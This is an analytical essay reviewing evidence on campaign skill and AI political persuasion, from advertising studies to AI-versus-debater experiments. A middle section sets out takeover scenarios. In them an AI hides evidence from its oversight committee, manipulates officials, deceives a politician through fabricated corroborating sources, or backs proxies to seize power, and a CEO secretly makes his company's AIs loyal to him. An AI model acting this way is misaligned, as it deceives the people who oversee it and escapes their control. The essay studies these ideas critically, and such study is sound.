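These results partly support the middle view. Advertising moves votes when one side advertises more than the other, so some of the stability of elections does come from rivals offsetting each other. But in a presidential race, even going from an extreme advertising deficit to an extreme lead shifts the vote by only half a point. The television studies also give little support to the idea that the first messages have most of the effect, because each additional advertisement appears to add about as much as the one before. However, a candidate with no campaign at all is well outside the range of the data.

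A lead in advertising also depends mostly on money. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite a figure that is closer to a measure of skill. Obama's staff estimated that better use of data made their television advertising about 14 per cent more efficient in 2012 than in 2008. All the Democratic advertising in a campaign changed the behaviour of about 1.1 per cent of the people it might have won over, so a 14 per cent improvement would change the behaviour of about another 0.15 per cent of them.

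### From votes to victories

Half a point sounds trivial, but candidates want to win, and the value of half a point depends on how close the race is. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, side A's chance of winning a two-party race is

P = Φ((F + g − 50)/σ)

Here g is the gain from superior skill, b(sA − sB), and Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The next table uses a forecast error of two points of vote share and a gain of half a point.

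| Expected share of the vote | Chance of winning without the gain | Chance of winning with the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 49% | 31% | 40% |
| 48% | 16% | 23% |
| 46% | 2% | 4% |

In a tied race, gaining half a point of the vote raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. For a side expected to lose by 46 to 54, the same gain raises it by less than two. A small gain in votes can therefore substantially improve the chance of winning, provided that the race is close. A party committee that gained half a point in each of twenty tied races could expect to win two more of them.

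If the forecast error is two points, the 22 extra advertisements studied by Spenkuch and Toniatti, worth a quarter of a point, would raise the chance of winning a tied race to 55 per cent. If the error were five points, even a gain of half a point would raise it to only 54 per cent.

### Whether a lead in skill can last

The main reply to the middle view is that parties copy each other so readily that a large gap in skill may never open, or may close before it matters. Across the races in the table of advertising effects, the average difference between the parties' advertising was close to zero for most offices. In the 2024 presidential race, the two sides again ran nearly equal amounts of advertising.

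Elections have fixed dates, though, so a lead in campaign technique has to last only until polling day. If a party discovers in September how to win an extra point and its rival needs three months to work out how, the party keeps the whole benefit for that election. Opponents can easily match television advertising because they can see it, but private experiments on which voters to avoid, like Working America's in 2016, are much harder to copy.

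A well-timed advertising lead does not guarantee a win. Romney led in advertising in the last weeks of 2012, when its effects had the least time to fade, and still lost. To change the result, a short-lived advantage has to be large as well as well timed, unless the race is very close.

### Telling a small return from equal skill

Since both explanations predict accurate forecasts, a useful test has to change the gap in skill and see whether the result follows.

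One way to tell whether b is large is to look at what happens when a party adopts a new method before its rival. If b is large, the party's results should rise above the fundamentals at first and fall back as the rival catches up. If b is small, its results should not change much at either stage. Another way is to follow individual strategists. Someone who beats the fundamentals in race after race, for different candidates and in different states, is probably contributing something, since luck would even out. However, strong candidates may hire the best strategists, so some of a strategist's apparent effect could be due to the candidates' appeal.

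A randomised trial would avoid that problem. A national party could send its best team to randomly chosen districts and an ordinary team to the others, giving both the same budget. Among the closest existing trials, Working America's canvassing suggests a small b for persuasion near a general election, while the Michigan letters about neighbours' voting records suggest a large b for turnout, at least in a quiet primary.

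No party is likely to be able to run the full trial in a single election, because the House of Representatives has only 435 seats. If results typically differ from the forecast by two points, the trial would need about 250 districts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point gain. If they differ by four points, it would need about 1,000 in each group.

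## The argument that an advanced AI would far exceed human politicians

Comparing human campaign teams can only show what skill is worth within the human range, no matter how many districts are included. A third group of writers expects advanced AI to go far beyond that range. Some think an AI would argue better than any person. Others think ordinary political skill would be enough if an AI could use it in millions of conversations at once, or on the few people who matter most. A single scenario often combines several of these claims, but each needs different evidence.

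### Superpowers and superhuman persuasion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. Two are political. "Social manipulation" would let an AI win support and talk its way out of human control, and "strategizing" would let it achieve distant goals despite opposition. The other four are hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

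Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group. An AI could outperform every living politician and still not meet this standard. It would not have to start with political talent, though, because an AI that was very good at AI research could use that ability to build its own social skills.

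Bostrom's case rests partly on a comparison with other animals, which have far less power than humans even though their brains are only somewhat smaller or simpler. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size, earlier in evolution, had brought no such gain in power. An AI might therefore have a far bigger brain than people without corresponding control over them, as an elephant does compared with a mouse. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that most arguments for catastrophic risk from AI assume that control over the world rises rapidly with intelligence. The person asking had not seen anyone quantify this.

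In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence (the post is reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). In Bostrom's takeover scenario the AI improves its own intelligence first, so if Altman is right, the political danger would come earlier than in that scenario. His prediction is hard to check because he defined neither threshold.

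Human evolution is also a reason to expect the opposite order. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that persuasive people probably had more children, so humans have had a long time to evolve to become good at persuasion. Evolution never selected for mathematics in the same way, so AI may have more room to surpass people in that field.

Two years later Altman was more worried about persuasion that nobody intends. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that learns from those conversations and subtly convinces people of something. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". But even small effects could matter, because one model used by both parties' supporters could push them all the same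 way, while rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

### Better arguments and more conversations

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, made the idea of superhuman political skill familiar. It describes an American company called OpenBrain whose AIs overtake people in one field after another. Scott Alexander defends including persuasion among these fields in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He regards charisma as a normal skill that some people learn faster than others, and expects an AI that learns even faster to surpass them.

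Alexander also argues from the shape of a bell curve. He suggests that Bill Clinton is as far above average in charisma as Usain Bolt is in running. If a law of nature stopped anyone from running faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed. Instead, a few people stand out, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are and that the true limit is higher.

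This is a good argument against a ceiling on charisma, which could follow a bell curve with no apparent upper limit. But if most voters will support their party whatever they hear, there is still a hard limit on how many votes charisma can win.

An AI no more persuasive than a person could still reach far more voters. In the scenario, there are 400,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-5, by November 2027, all sharing a single memory. If each copy held one 15-minute conversation after another, day and night, they would hold 38 million a day. A campaign would need 1.2 million full-time canvassers to match that. In about four days, Agent-5 could speak to as many people as voted in the 2024 presidential election.

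But holding more conversations only multiplies the effect of each one. If a conversation converts one voter in 800, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess, then conversations with all 155 million voters would convert about 194,000 and move the national margin by a quarter of a percentage point. The argument from scale works only where people agree to talk and an ordinary conversation has a worthwhile effect.

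An AI could also know more about each listener. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that an AI able to simulate a person accurately could test many arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked best. A third doubts that arguments matter most. Charles Manson, for example, controlled his followers through drugs and power games, and better wording would not have replaced those. Still, information can make up for a lack of eloquence, as it seems to have done in the Oregon letters about a senator's record.

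### Advising the powerful

An AI may not need to persuade the public. In the "Superhuman Politicking" passage of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is secretly working against its makers. It has read OpenBrain's emails and internal messages and knows what evidence would make its oversight committee stop the project. It makes sure that such evidence never appears, and produces impressive prototypes that encourage the committee to give it more freedom. By December, members of Congress, senior officials and military leaders are talking to it for hours a day. It arranges trades of favours between them and adjusts its advice to suit its own aims.

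The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, explains that it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, although the heading suggests extraordinary skill. The committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and its members are afraid of losing to China, so Agent-5 mostly has to persuade people to continue what they are already doing. The scenario therefore depends much more on access and trust than on large gains from greater political skill.

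*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI might earn that trust and then use it to deceive. In its example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI wants the politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is disloyal. Over a month, the chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all seem to support the claim, but all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

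A rival AI could expose the lie. The essay argues that the rival might collude instead, or never see the evidence, and that officials who distrust their AIs will lose out to officials who trust them. The last point is the weakest, because trusting an AI helps an official only while its advice is mostly good, and an official who sacks a loyal adviser because of a lie is also worse off.

In Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive takes power by secretly making his company's AIs loyal to him. They write his speeches, tell him what to post, promote favourable stories on social media and quietly sabotage his rivals. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him as a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the people around the president with his own. The project's members put the chance of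 a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that AI itself does not take over. The scenario assumes that one company is far ahead, that its AIs do what their developers intend, and that nobody can check whom they are loyal to.

LessWrong readers discussing *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* disagreed about how much skill the plot needs. One sceptic guessed, with low confidence, that biased feeds and slight sabotage would multiply the odds of success by no more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would turn a 0.1 per cent chance into 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance into 9 per cent. Only someone who already had about a 10 per cent chance would become the favourite. The sceptic doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, even though it controlled what millions of people watched.

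Another reader replied by analogy that a single robot would need to be vastly superhuman to defeat the United States Army, but a million robots might do it if each were an expert fighter. Kastner thought that an AI as good at politics as the best humans would have a strong chance if it also knew what every important person wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. The sceptic accepted that a wildly superhuman politician would probably succeed. They disagreed about whether coordination can replace superhuman skill, and neither had evidence to settle it.

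Kastner also notes that the chief executive starts with power and prestige, which fits Patel's view that power comes mainly from authority and trust. A brilliant AI has no such authority of its own, but it could borrow some by advising someone who has it.

### Leaders who gained great power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who believed in an efficient market for power. The friend thought that people compete for power so keenly that nobody can gain much of it easily, and that society, unlike software, adapts to new tricks. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a country, so a superintelligent AI could too. The AI could choose ambitious people as proxies, help them rise, and put more effort into those who made progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order whole industries to be built, and according to the essay, that much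 power would let an AI stop depending on people.

Lyndon Johnson is a better documented case of political skill. In *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, which draws on Robert Caro's biography, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Johnson was so much better informed, faster and more skilled than other politicians that he was in effect playing by more favourable rules.

As leader of the Senate's majority party, Johnson had unusual control over when it voted. During a debate on the minimum wage, he noticed that most of his bill's strongest opponents, liberal and conservative, had wandered off the floor, and he called the vote at once. Suppose that 30 per cent of the time, a majority of the senators present support a bill. A leader who must hold the vote at a fixed hour has a 30 per cent chance of winning, but one who can check at five separate times and call the vote as soon as there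 is a majority has an 83 per cent chance, without changing anyone's mind.

Johnson knew how each senator was likely to vote and what might change that. An AI could keep similar notes on millions of people. It would need much more memory and time than Johnson had, but no more understanding or talent.

The conquistadors' success suggests that even a modest advantage can be enough. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and, two years later, captured the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo thinks Spanish weapons explain only part of this, and that Cortés was also more experienced at this kind of diplomacy than the people he defeated.

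### Failed attempts, crises and rivals

Arguments based on famous leaders leave out the many people who tried and failed. The LessWrong essay accepts that most fail, but argues that trying must help because such open hunger for power is rare in the population and common among dictators. Suppose that 500 people in a country have this ambition and one of them becomes dictator. Ambition has raised their chances far above an ordinary citizen's, but only to 1 in 500. To show that skill matters too, a historian would have to compare the winner with the other 499.

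Backing many candidates would help an AI with this problem. If it supported 100 of the 500, it would have a one in five chance of backing the winner even if its support made no difference. But every extra proxy could also expose the plan. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of the 100 would expose it would be 63 per cent.

Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that three conquerors of separate empires came from the same small region in the same period, and that few similar expeditions failed. This is a stronger reply than listing more famous conquerors would be. But smallpox and civil war helped the conquerors in the Americas, and Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, has changed his mind about how much they mattered. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, had no such help, though he had better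 ships than his opponents.

Crises were at least as important to the dictators. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. His talents cannot have changed much in four years, but the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work. Lenin did not foresee his opportunity. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, and the tsar fell within two months.

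The essay replies that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one, and that mass unemployment due to AI might be that crisis. The point about waiting is more convincing, since Lenin exploited a crisis he had not predicted. But if success requires a crisis, the historical examples provide little evidence about what an AI could achieve in a stable country.

Rivals also react. Other European powers formed one coalition after another against Napoleon and removed him, but only after he had ruled France for more than fourteen years. Johnson told liberals and conservatives contradictory things in private, and Irving thinks that much of his success would have disappeared if they had compared notes. An AI that told millions of people what each wanted to hear would run the same risk on a much larger scale. Persuasion might be no less important, though, when AIs compete closely. In *What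 happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, several rivals are closely matched and persuasion plays a larger role than in *AI 2027*.

Johnson's career suggests that political skill has more effect in a small group than on the public. He dominated a Senate of 96 members. In the 1948 primary that put him there, he greatly outspent his opponent, toured Texas by helicopter and, by Irving's account, bought tens of thousands of votes. He still won by only 87 votes out of nearly a million.

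### What each claim predicts

Only the claim about better arguments requires an AI to be more skilled than any person, and it also requires that extra skill to make the arguments much more persuasive. The other claims could hold for an AI with human-level skill if it had enough copies, information or access.

| Claim about an advanced AI | Skill needed | What an experiment should find if it is right |
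|---|---|---|
| It argues better than anyone | Above the best humans | It beats expert persuaders who have the same time and information, and stronger models keep widening the lead |
| It holds millions of conversations | Ordinary human | A single conversation still has an effect in real life, including when the other side also uses AI |
| It knows each listener | Ordinary human, with more information | It persuades people more when it has their own profile than when it has a stranger's |
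| It coordinates many actors | Roughly that of the best humans | In a mock legislature, a faction with one shared AI adviser beats a faction whose members have separate copies that cannot communicate |
| It wins over a few powerful people | That of a good lobbyist, with access and trust | People accept a false recommendation more often from an AI that has advised them well for weeks than from a new one |

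Researchers can test the first three claims on ordinary volunteers. The last two are harder to test, because officials with real power are unlikely to let an experimenter deceive them, and volunteers in a simulation have much less to lose. Tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027* do not test these claims either, since the players decide how persuasive the AIs are.

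## Does more persuasive skill move more people?

Researchers have run experiments with volunteers to test whether better persuaders change more minds, studying both political professionals and AI. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) used a large survey experiment to measure how far each of 172 messages on 21 political issues changed opinions. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results, and both groups did barely better than chance.

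Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that experience and knowledge of the issue made no meaningful difference to how well people predicted which messages would persuade, although 91 per cent of the practitioners worked directly on messaging. Recognising a persuasive message is a different skill from writing one. The messages also came from sources such as advocacy groups and prominent politicians, so the really bad ones may already have been excluded. But a consultant who can't tell which of ten drafts is best will usually send a weaker one.

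Campaigns can make up for poor judgement by testing their advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 survey experiments in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video advertisements. On average, one viewing moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects had a standard deviation of about half the average, so an advertisement 50 per cent more or less persuasive than average is not unusual.

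Nobody seems to know in advance what makes some advertisements work better than others. Research assistants coded the advertisements for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics and consultants consider important. The features that predicted success in one set of races generally did not predict it in the next.

If a campaign makes ten advertisements whose effects follow a bell curve with this spread, the best will on average be about 77 per cent more effective than a typical one. Tests are never exact, though, and if their chance error is as large as the real differences between advertisements, the one that tests best will on average be only about 54 per cent more effective than a typical one. An AI could write fifty advertisements instead of ten, but even with perfect tests this would raise the gain only from 77 to 112 per cent.

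Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on experiments that test its advertisements. In their simulations, they assume that the average effect and the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion outside a survey. Testing is therefore a better investment than relying on intuition, but a gain of 50 per cent on an effect of 0.8 points is only 0.4 points, measured just after a participant has watched the advertisement.

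### Contests between AI and experts

In a conversation, unlike in a thirty-second advertisement, a persuader can respond to what the other person says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders of very different ability with leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Paid volunteers rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

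The researchers picked 87 strong persuaders from a tournament that had started with 1,154 members of an online survey panel. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

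Forty-three debaters later tried again after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
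| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every group, with an average effect of about 13 points in most of these comparisons and nearly 14 in the experiment with the coached debaters. Among volunteers who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. (In a further experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.)

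The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, 9.9 points, was also about four points below the AI average. The estimation method pulls each person's result towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

Among people, the gains from greater skill seem modest and shrink as skill rises. Picking roughly the best tenth of an ordinary panel added 2.5 points. The debaters, who had competed for nine years on average, added only 1.1 more, and the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. Coaching added about one point in a before-and-after comparison of the same debaters, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may have had no effect. Without the AI results, researchers could reasonably have concluded that even the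 most skilled persuaders can move people by only about ten points.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the volunteers again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14 per cent of AI's initial effect and 5 per cent of the human persuaders' remained. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

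### Volume of information

The evidence suggests that the AI won by writing more and replying faster, rather than by reading people better or choosing its words more cleverly. It sent 294 words in less than a second, while a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that had to write replies of about the debaters' length at about their speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI could still choose its arguments and adapt them to the listener, so if its lead had come from a subtler strategy, at least some of it should have remained.

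The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Volunteers' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell most. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

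However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies that they then made only four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters' claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average, so quality probably matters, and an AI that matched their quality without making fewer claims might do better still.

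It is also unclear why extra claims help. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about. If the second explanation is right, an AI that knew the listener well could get the same result with far fewer words. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and an opponent with an equally long list could spoil that impression.

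The contest rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A volunteer who texts voters from a library of ready-made answers would not face those limits and might close part of the gap.

### Training, instructions and model size

Researchers can also vary the AI's skill directly and measure how its results change. The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 19 models argued for 707 positions on political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers again measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

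Post-training, here meaning further training to make a model more persuasive, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. In the successful method, which resembled advertisement testing, researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change the listener's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had almost no effect.

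The model's instructions also mattered. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could, a gain of 27 per cent. Two techniques well regarded by psychologists and campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out people's experiences.

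The table uses the baselines that Hackenburg and colleagues give in the version of the study accepted by *Science*. All figures are in points.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the best predicted reply, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best predicted reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
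| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Choosing among drafts helped the commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. But a small open-source model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had a bigger effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one, though the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points.

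Earlier research had found that making a model larger does little to make a single message more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed almost 26,000 Americans short arguments written by 24 models or by people. A model's effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Doubling the number of parameters therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 14 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion.

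Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent English, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The best models of 2024 already did all three perfectly, so the researchers expected even larger models to be only slightly more persuasive, and estimated a maximum effect of about 12 points. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

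That ceiling applies to a short text by a model not trained to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message. The 2025 experiments were much larger, so their result deserves more weight.

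### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such a model would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate.

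The models seem to make false claims because they make so many claims, and the false ones don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell further, but it became no more persuasive. Listeners' suspicions offer little protection against false claims, however. In the later contests with experts, listeners were about as likely to suspect lying whether a large or small share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

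In a real campaign, rivals and journalists have a strong incentive to look for such errors. A party whose chatbot got three claims in ten wrong would give them errors to publicize, and none of these experiments includes the damage from being caught.

### Knowing the listener

An AI that knows each voter should be able to choose arguments to suit them. Campaigns call this microtargeting, and the idea is older than chatbots. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested it in 2023 and found that tailored messages could have an advantage, but its size varied a good deal between policies. According to MIT Sloan, targeting on one characteristic worked as well as targeting on several, such as ideology, age and moral values.

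Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether AI-written messages are more persuasive when tailored to the reader. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message based on their own characteristics, a message based on incorrect ones, or the best general message it could. The general message moved opinions by 6.2 points, the correctly targeted one by 4.8 and the wrongly targeted one by 3.1. The correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly in effect from either alternative, and basing messages on more characteristics did not make them more persuasive.

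Results varied by issue. On support for NATO, messages tailored to a person's correct profile moved opinion nearly five points more than messages tailored to a false one, but the general message still moved it more than either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 relied on crude ideas of what, say, a young Democrat believes.

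Some evidence points the other way. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, arranged online debates with 820 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 82 per cent higher than if they had debated a person. If 30 per cent of people would move after debating a person, about 44 per cent would do so after debating GPT-4 with this information. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. But one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

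*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports a consistent but small benefit from matching advertisements to personality, though this was measured by how persuasive people thought the advertisements were.

The 2025 experiments give the most precise estimate, a gain of 0.43 points with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The benefit is real but small, and it may understate the value of knowing the listener. Even an AI with no profile learns what the other person thinks from their replies, so a profile adds only what those replies leave out. These trials also test what to say to people already recruited, whereas Working America gained votes in 2016 by using personal data to decide whom to visit.

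### The shape of the curve

AI beat the experts in these contests, but it only matched them when it had to write at their pace. So far there is little sign that stronger models are increasing its lead.

Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness. The newer models in the contests with experts averaged 13 to 14 points, no more than the 15.9 estimated for the best combination in 2025, although the issues and the length of the conversations differed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four leading models in November 2025 and found that they differed in persuasiveness, with Grok 4 the least persuasive.

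Comparing the restricted and unrestricted versions of the AI gives a rough idea of how the effect of each extra claim changes as the number of claims grows. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, which fits the data well, one more claim adds about 0.3 points when the AI is making 12 and about 0.1 when it is making 37. Tripling the number again, to about 110, would add about four more points.

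A reader would struggle to take in three times as much text. The AI was already sending about 1,900 words per conversation, in between six and seven replies of 294 words each, which would take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as much would take 24 minutes, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

More persuasive skill still produces larger effects, but the gains are shrinking. AI's immediate effect is about one and a half times that of elite debaters, a substantial lead but far smaller than a chess engine's over a grandmaster. The main reason for caution is that earlier ceilings applied only to particular methods. Conversations exceeded the 12-point limit for single messages, and an AI that could write faster exceeded the limit of about ten points for human persuaders. Data on existing methods cannot rule out that another new method will raise the limit again.

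### Policy attitudes and political skill

These experiments measure how well someone argues for a policy in writing to a stranger who is paid to read carefully. This is a fair test of one political skill, and it resembles a ballot measure campaign more than a general election. But the debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue most persuasively, while real campaigners often have to defend positions they would rather not discuss.

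Attitudes towards candidates may be harder to shift, and the AI's particular strength may be less useful for shifting them. Its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among volunteers who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Broockman and Kalla's messages about Biden and Trump showed a similar pattern. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, its advantage should be smallest in a presidential race between two familiar candidates.

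Attention may matter more than skill. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly added its arguments to people's everyday conversations shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

These tests leave out much of what politicians do. More factual arguments would not have replaced Lyndon Johnson's sense of timing in the Senate, for example. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so the results do not show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend, a union official or a trusted local politician.

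No one argued the other side in these experiments, either. If both campaigns used similar models, most of AI's lead over skilled humans would disappear. An experiment could test this by having two persuaders argue opposite positions to the same volunteer, and comparing the results when an AI faces a human debater with the results when it faces another AI.

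## Do conversations with AI change candidate choice and political action?

People can change their opinion about a policy in a survey without doing anything more, but a campaign needs them to choose its candidate and then vote, sign petitions or give money. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's choices before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

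### The 2024 presidential race

In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Each also named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a president that mattered most to them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump, which took about eight minutes. The researchers instructed the models to stay positive, respectful and factual, to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

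After the conversations, the two groups' average preferences were 2.9 points further apart than their starting positions would predict (confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). People who opposed the model's candidate moved most, and the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Discussing policy had a larger effect than discussing personality, as the regression results imply a gap between the groups of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality.

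An average shift of 3.9 scale points doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of votes changed. If 100 Trump supporters all moved from 90 to 86, their average would fall by four points, but Trump would keep every vote. The average would fall by the same amount if four of them moved from 100 to 0 and the other 96 didn't move, but Trump would then lose four votes.

Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people whom they would vote for that day, if anyone. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump model. The increases were similar among both candidates' supporters, probably because the models converted a few opponents and made a few wavering supporters more likely to vote. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

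The AI conversations moved voting intentions perhaps two or three times as much as one viewing of an advertisement did in Hewitt and colleagues' tests from the 2020 presidential race, but the conversations took eight minutes. In the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues accept that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political advertisements, particularly in the presidential race.

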